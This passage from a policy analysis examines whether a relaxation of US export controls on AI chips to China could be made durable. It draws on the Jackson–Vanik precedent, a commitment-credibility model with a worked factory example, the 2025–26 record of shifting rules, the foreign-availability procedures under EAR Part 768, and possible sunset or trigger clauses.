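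Export controls remained outside these agreements. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November within the two countries' existing trade-talks framework. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round. Because the same officials handle trade and AI, the two governments could more easily link chips to safety commitments, but they could also exchange concessions on chips for concessions on tariffs or farm goods. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

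American officials have also softened their language. In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. But he also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). An agreement that left the two countries equal in AI might not satisfy that demand.

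The United Nations is pursuing a broader agreement. On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day, he called for common safety baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods could help the United States and China verify compliance with an agreement of their own. But at the Shenzhen summit a few days earlier, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

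For now, the two governments are setting up ways to talk about AI but are not negotiating what either may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve such talks. Chan also considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

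## Why an exit might not last

However a relaxation is designed, a later government can restore the old controls, or officials can write new ones with much the same effect. Both are more likely if the original controls never had a stated target, because nobody can then show that they have served their purpose.

### No agreed target

In December 2026, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, described a recent visit to Washington. Several people there had said that stricter export controls and stronger defences against distillation would give the United States a larger lead, so it could slow its own AI development more comfortably. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, though the policies they favoured implied "the larger, the better".

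These conversations were not a survey, but Tang and Tran, who write for the Institute for Security and Technology, found the same gap in official policy. They ask what end state the controls should bring about and how officials should measure success, which they consider more fundamental questions than how to enforce the H200 rule.

A numerical target for the American lead might not make an exit last either. Qian thinks the lead that Americans want depends less on benchmarks than on how threatening China seems. In Qian's view, people who accept that Chinese models are behind still worry about China's talent, electricity and data. Qian considers most of these worries misplaced. For example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese. But if such worries determine how large a lead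 is enough, officials could reach their target and then find a new reason to raise it.

### How a control outlives its purpose

The stated purpose of the chip controls has already shifted. BIS introduced them to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, and said it was trying not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. By December 2024, CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* described the goal of the new limits on high-bandwidth memory as degrading China's AI industry. In 2025, the controls became leverage in trade talks. If China's armed forces could get all the chips they needed at home, the original purpose would lapse, but holding back China's AI industry and keeping leverage in trade talks could still justify the controls.

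The aim of the chip controls was ambiguous from the beginning. According to The Wire China, President Biden told his staff to keep them narrow and "use a scalpel", but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China in general.

The Jackson–Vanik amendment, an older trade restriction, shows how long a control can stay in law after it has achieved its purpose. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to press the Soviet Union to let Jewish citizens leave. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in 1994 President Clinton found that Russia fully complied with the emigration requirements. Russian goods received normal tariffs, but only Congress could remove Russia from the law, which it did not do until December 2012.

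In those 18 years, members of Congress used the amendment as leverage in unrelated disputes, including one over Russian restrictions on American poultry. Congress finally acted after Russia joined the World Trade Organization, because the amendment then kept American exporters from getting the full benefits of Russian membership. The same act imposed new sanctions on Russian officials accused of human rights abuses.

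Jackson–Vanik had a clear purpose and a condition that officials could check, but it outlasted that purpose by almost two decades. The chip controls have no such condition, but they cost American companies far more than Jackson–Vanik did in its later years, so those companies have a stronger reason to lobby to end them.

### Why a promise has to be believed

A government could announce today that it will relax its controls later, hoping that China will invest less in replacing American chips. *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu) shows when such a promise can work. In its model, a government taxes its exports to a rival country, where workers can either produce goods or do research. Research brings profits only later, so people do less of it if they expect those profits to be lower or if interest rates rise.

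If the government can commit to a schedule of taxes, it can make its exports expensive now and cheaper later. The high prices now reduce what the rival's consumers can buy, which raises interest rates. The cheaper imports later reduce the profits that the rival's researchers expect. Both effects lead the rival to do less research.

The plan fails if the government cannot commit to keeping the tax down. By the time it has to keep that promise, the rival has already made its research decisions, so the government does better by raising the tax. Researchers in the rival country foresee this and ignore the promise. The government then has to subsidise its own research instead, because better technology at home affects the rival's prospects whether or not anyone trusts the government.

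In the simplest version of the model, with two countries and one industry, once technology stops changing, a government chooses the same tax whether or not it can commit to future policy. This suggests that credibility matters most while a rival is still catching up.

The model is only a rough guide to chip controls. It covers taxes, not bans, and its government cares about its citizens' consumption, not their security. The result also depends on how strongly consumers prefer steady spending from year to year, and a weak enough preference would reverse it. The main version assumes that the rival's government does nothing in response.

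The basic logic still applies to a company that is deciding whether to build a chip factory. Suppose the factory costs $6 billion and lasts five years. It earns $2 billion a year while controls keep American chips out, and $0.5 billion a year once they return. If the controls stay, it earns $10 billion and is worth building. If they end after two years, it earns only $5.5 billion and is not. If p is the chance that the United States keeps a promise to end them after two years, the company expects to earn:

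5.5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 4.5p billion dollars

The factory's expected earnings are less than $6 billion only if the promise is more than 89 percent credible. A promise to lift the controls after one year would reduce those earnings further, so that promise would need to be only 67 percent credible. Promises to lift the controls in the distant future therefore have to be the most credible, although they are also the easiest to break.

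If a US promise to lift the controls persuades a Chinese company not to build a chip factory, China will have fewer chips of its own two years later. The controls will then be worth more to the United States than if the factory had been built, which gives it a reason to break the promise.

Beijing can also make the promise irrelevant by blocking American chips or covering the factory's losses. No promise can affect factories that already exist.

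### The American record in 2025 and 2026

A Chinese company that wanted to estimate p could start with what the United States has done recently:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
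| July 2025 | BIS drops a licence requirement on chip-design software, and the government says it will license the H20 again | Looser |
| August 2025 | The government approves H20 exports in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| 29 August 2025 | BIS requires Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to ship tools to their Chinese subsidiaries | Tighter |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 exports to China case by case | Looser |
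| Between May and November 2026 | BIS issues guidance to stop overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips without a licence | Tighter |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect | Tighter |

The policy changed direction four times in 22 months. The H20 ban lasted about three months, much less than it takes to plan and build a chip factory. When BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates American export controls (Snyder, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*). It therefore loosened one restriction and tightened another on the same day.

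Some of these changes fit a consistent policy of selling China older chips while closing off indirect routes to the best ones. But The Wire China's interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials suggest a less orderly process. Some said the H20 deal was not a deliberate change of strategy and blamed the loss of expert staff, especially at the National Security Council, which left policy on Chinese technology to the president's whim. Nvidia's Jensen Huang could negotiate with the president directly.

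Given this record, a Chinese chipmaker would have little reason to put p as high as 67 percent. Tang and Tran expect Chinese companies to treat the H200 as a stopgap while domestic production grows. They add that each new American condition can shorten how long China depends on American technology.

A government may still prefer not to commit. If it had promised to end the controls in 2028 and a Chinese model with dangerous hacking abilities appeared in 2027, it would want to be free to keep the controls in place. But if it reserves that freedom, its promises do little to slow China's chip industry.

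### The law on foreign availability

American regulations already contain a procedure for ending a control once a country can get comparable goods elsewhere. It is Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS administers. Any company can submit evidence, and a control qualifies for removal only if the foreign product meets all four criteria in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*:

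| Criterion | What it requires | How Chinese AI chips might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Met, since Chinese companies can buy Huawei's chips |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | Open to dispute, because BIS says that using Ascend chips violates American controls |
| Sufficient quantity | For countries such as China, enough to meet the country's military needs | Disputed |
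| Comparable quality | The item is similar in function, performance, service life and other relevant features | Plausible for a comparison with the H20, but not with Nvidia's newest chips |

China could meet the quantity criterion long before chip parity, because its armed forces need far fewer chips than its economy does. Procurement documents cast doubt on Nvidia's claim that China already has enough domestic chips for military use. FDD (2026) cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces kept buying Nvidia chips even as Huawei's share of the processors they used grew. The Nvidia chips were reportedly for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games.

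The requirement for a non-US source could delay a finding for much longer. In 1988, GAO said that a product meets this criterion only if it is not subject to American export controls. Officials could use the foreign direct product rule to argue that no Chinese chip qualifies until Chinese factories stop using American equipment and technology.

If the commerce secretary finds that all four criteria are met, BIS must remove the national security control unless the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, and the president can extend it for up to twelve more months by certifying to Congress that talks to end the foreign supply are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the control. The drafters had in mind talks with an ally that was selling to the Soviet bloc. If the supplier is Huawei, the United States would have to ask China to stop supplying itself, so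 the talks would almost certainly fail.

On paper, this is the closest thing to an exit condition in the American rules. But it covers only controls imposed for national security, and the regulations control advanced AI chips for "regional stability", a foreign-policy ground. A positive finding would therefore probably leave the main chip controls in place.

The procedure has also rarely ended a control. GAO found that Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and completed nine:

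- Two led to decontrol, of automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and of a type of infrared detector.
- Three ended with a clarification that the product did not need a licence in the first place.
- Four found no foreign availability, so the controls stayed.

The law envisaged 90 days for an assessment, but the completed ones took 16 months on average, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Commerce needed only to consult the Defense Department, but it was reluctant to publish a finding that Defense disputed. Defense often objected to findings that would end a control and had never opposed one that would keep a control in place. Lawmakers had passed the 1985 amendments to reduce the number of controlled products, but GAO told Congress in March 1987 that the amendments had not done so.

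At that pace, an assessment and a full-length override would together take almost three years. By then, Nvidia would probably have replaced the chip with a newer one that was still subject to export controls.

Companies now make little use of the procedure. The office that ran it had a budget of about $1.2 million in 1987. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2016) estimated two submissions a year and a yearly cost to the government of about $42,000. In June 2026, Part 768 still required officials to consult the defunct CoCom and listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, alongside China and Russia.

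### Officials' discretion and Congress

Officials can undo a relaxation without changing any rule by not answering licence applications. In September 2025, The Wire China reported that approvals had stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications unresolved. A company with a legal right to apply may therefore still be unable to sell.

An exit written into law would be harder to reverse than one made by regulation, but Congress is mainly considering bills that would keep controls in place. The AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, would not tie the end of its chip ban to Chinese progress. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed by February 2026, would extend export-control law to cloud computing. Once such limits are in law, a president who thinks they have become pointless may have to keep them, as Clinton did with limits on computer exports in 2001.

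Congress could make an exit last by passing a law that ends the chip controls under stated conditions. A president could not then restore them as easily as BIS can rewrite a regulation, so Chinese companies would have more reason to believe the law than a promise from the Commerce Department.

### Clauses that could end or restore a control

| Clause | Who decides | On what evidence | How easily officials can override it |
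|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset: the control ends on a set date | Whoever writes the rule, in advance | None is needed on the date itself | Easily, if they can renew the control or use other powers |
| Automatic trigger: the control ends when a measure reaches a set value | Whoever takes the measurement | A named figure, such as the compute ratio | Less easily, but they can delay the measurement or change the method |
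| Periodic review: officials reconsider the control at set intervals | The agency that runs the control | Whatever the agency considers relevant | Very easily, by concluding that the control is still necessary |
| Reimposition: the control returns after a stated event | The president or an agency | Proof of the event, such as diversion to an army | Easily, if the event is vague |

Sunset clauses have a poor record in American export controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which authorised the whole system until 2018, was temporary. It lapsed several times when Congress failed to renew it, but presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force.

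The compute ratio cannot serve as a trigger for now because it cannot be measured reliably enough. Officials could more easily check whether Chinese data centres still buy American chips when American and Chinese chips are both freely available, but not while either government blocks sales.

Periodic review is the weakest of these clauses because the control continues if officials do nothing. It would be better for the control to end by default. For example, it might lapse in 2030 unless BIS published evidence that Chinese factories still met less than half of China's demand for AI chips. In 1987, both houses of Congress passed bills with a similar default. Exporters would not have needed a licence if Commerce missed its deadline for a finding on foreign availability. A president could still use emergency powers, but would have to do so openly.

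A reimposition clause makes a relaxation easier for cautious officials to accept but less believable. In the factory example, suppose the company otherwise trusts the promise. If a narrow clause brings the controls back only when inspectors prove military diversion, and the company puts the chance of that at 5 percent, p is 95 percent and it does not build the factory. If a vague clause raises the chance of reimposition to 30 percent, p falls to 70 percent and the company builds it.

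The threat to reimpose chip controls also weakens as China catches up. Until China reaches chip parity, restoring the controls can still deny it something valuable, so a later government may be tempted to do so. After that, restoring them would achieve very little, so a relaxation at that point is more likely to last.

### What could remain after chip controls end

Some restrictions could remain after the controls on finished chips end. Controls on chipmaking tools would be the most useful to keep, as long as Chinese factories depend on foreign machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), these controls already have a gap, because SMIC and Huawei still obtain older immersion machines and adapt them to make AI chips.

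Limits on maintenance could restrict China's use of machines it already has, which a sales ban cannot do. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have disagreed over whether to let their citizens service machinery in China, and American rules have been the strictest. Such limits would become less effective as Chinese engineers learned to maintain or replace the machines.

The government could also keep restrictions on military buyers while letting ordinary companies import chips. This would resemble the first Trump administration's policy, which the Congressional Research Service describes as mostly restricting named Chinese companies such as Huawei. That approach failed at first because suppliers kept selling to Huawei after the United States blacklisted it in 2019, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. The government closed that gap in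 2020 by invoking the foreign direct product rule.

A ban on military buyers would still be hard to enforce, since China's armed forces sought Nvidia chips even under the much broader controls. Once China makes equally good chips, its armed forces could also buy them at home. The ban would then only keep American companies from supplying a rival's military, but it would cost those companies little.

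Limits on rented computing power are easier to adjust than limits on chip sales, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group discussed stricter checks on renting the most advanced systems and easier access to older ones. Customers could evade a size limit by splitting a job among several clusters. If they could use ten, officials might have to set the limit ten times lower, which would bring more ordinary researchers and companies under scrutiny. Chinese companies might also prefer to own their chips, because a provider can cut off rented access.

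American developers already limit model outputs to hinder distillation, and they could continue to do so without any export control. Even if China had caught up in chips, these limits would be worth keeping, but only while American models could still do things that Chinese models could not.
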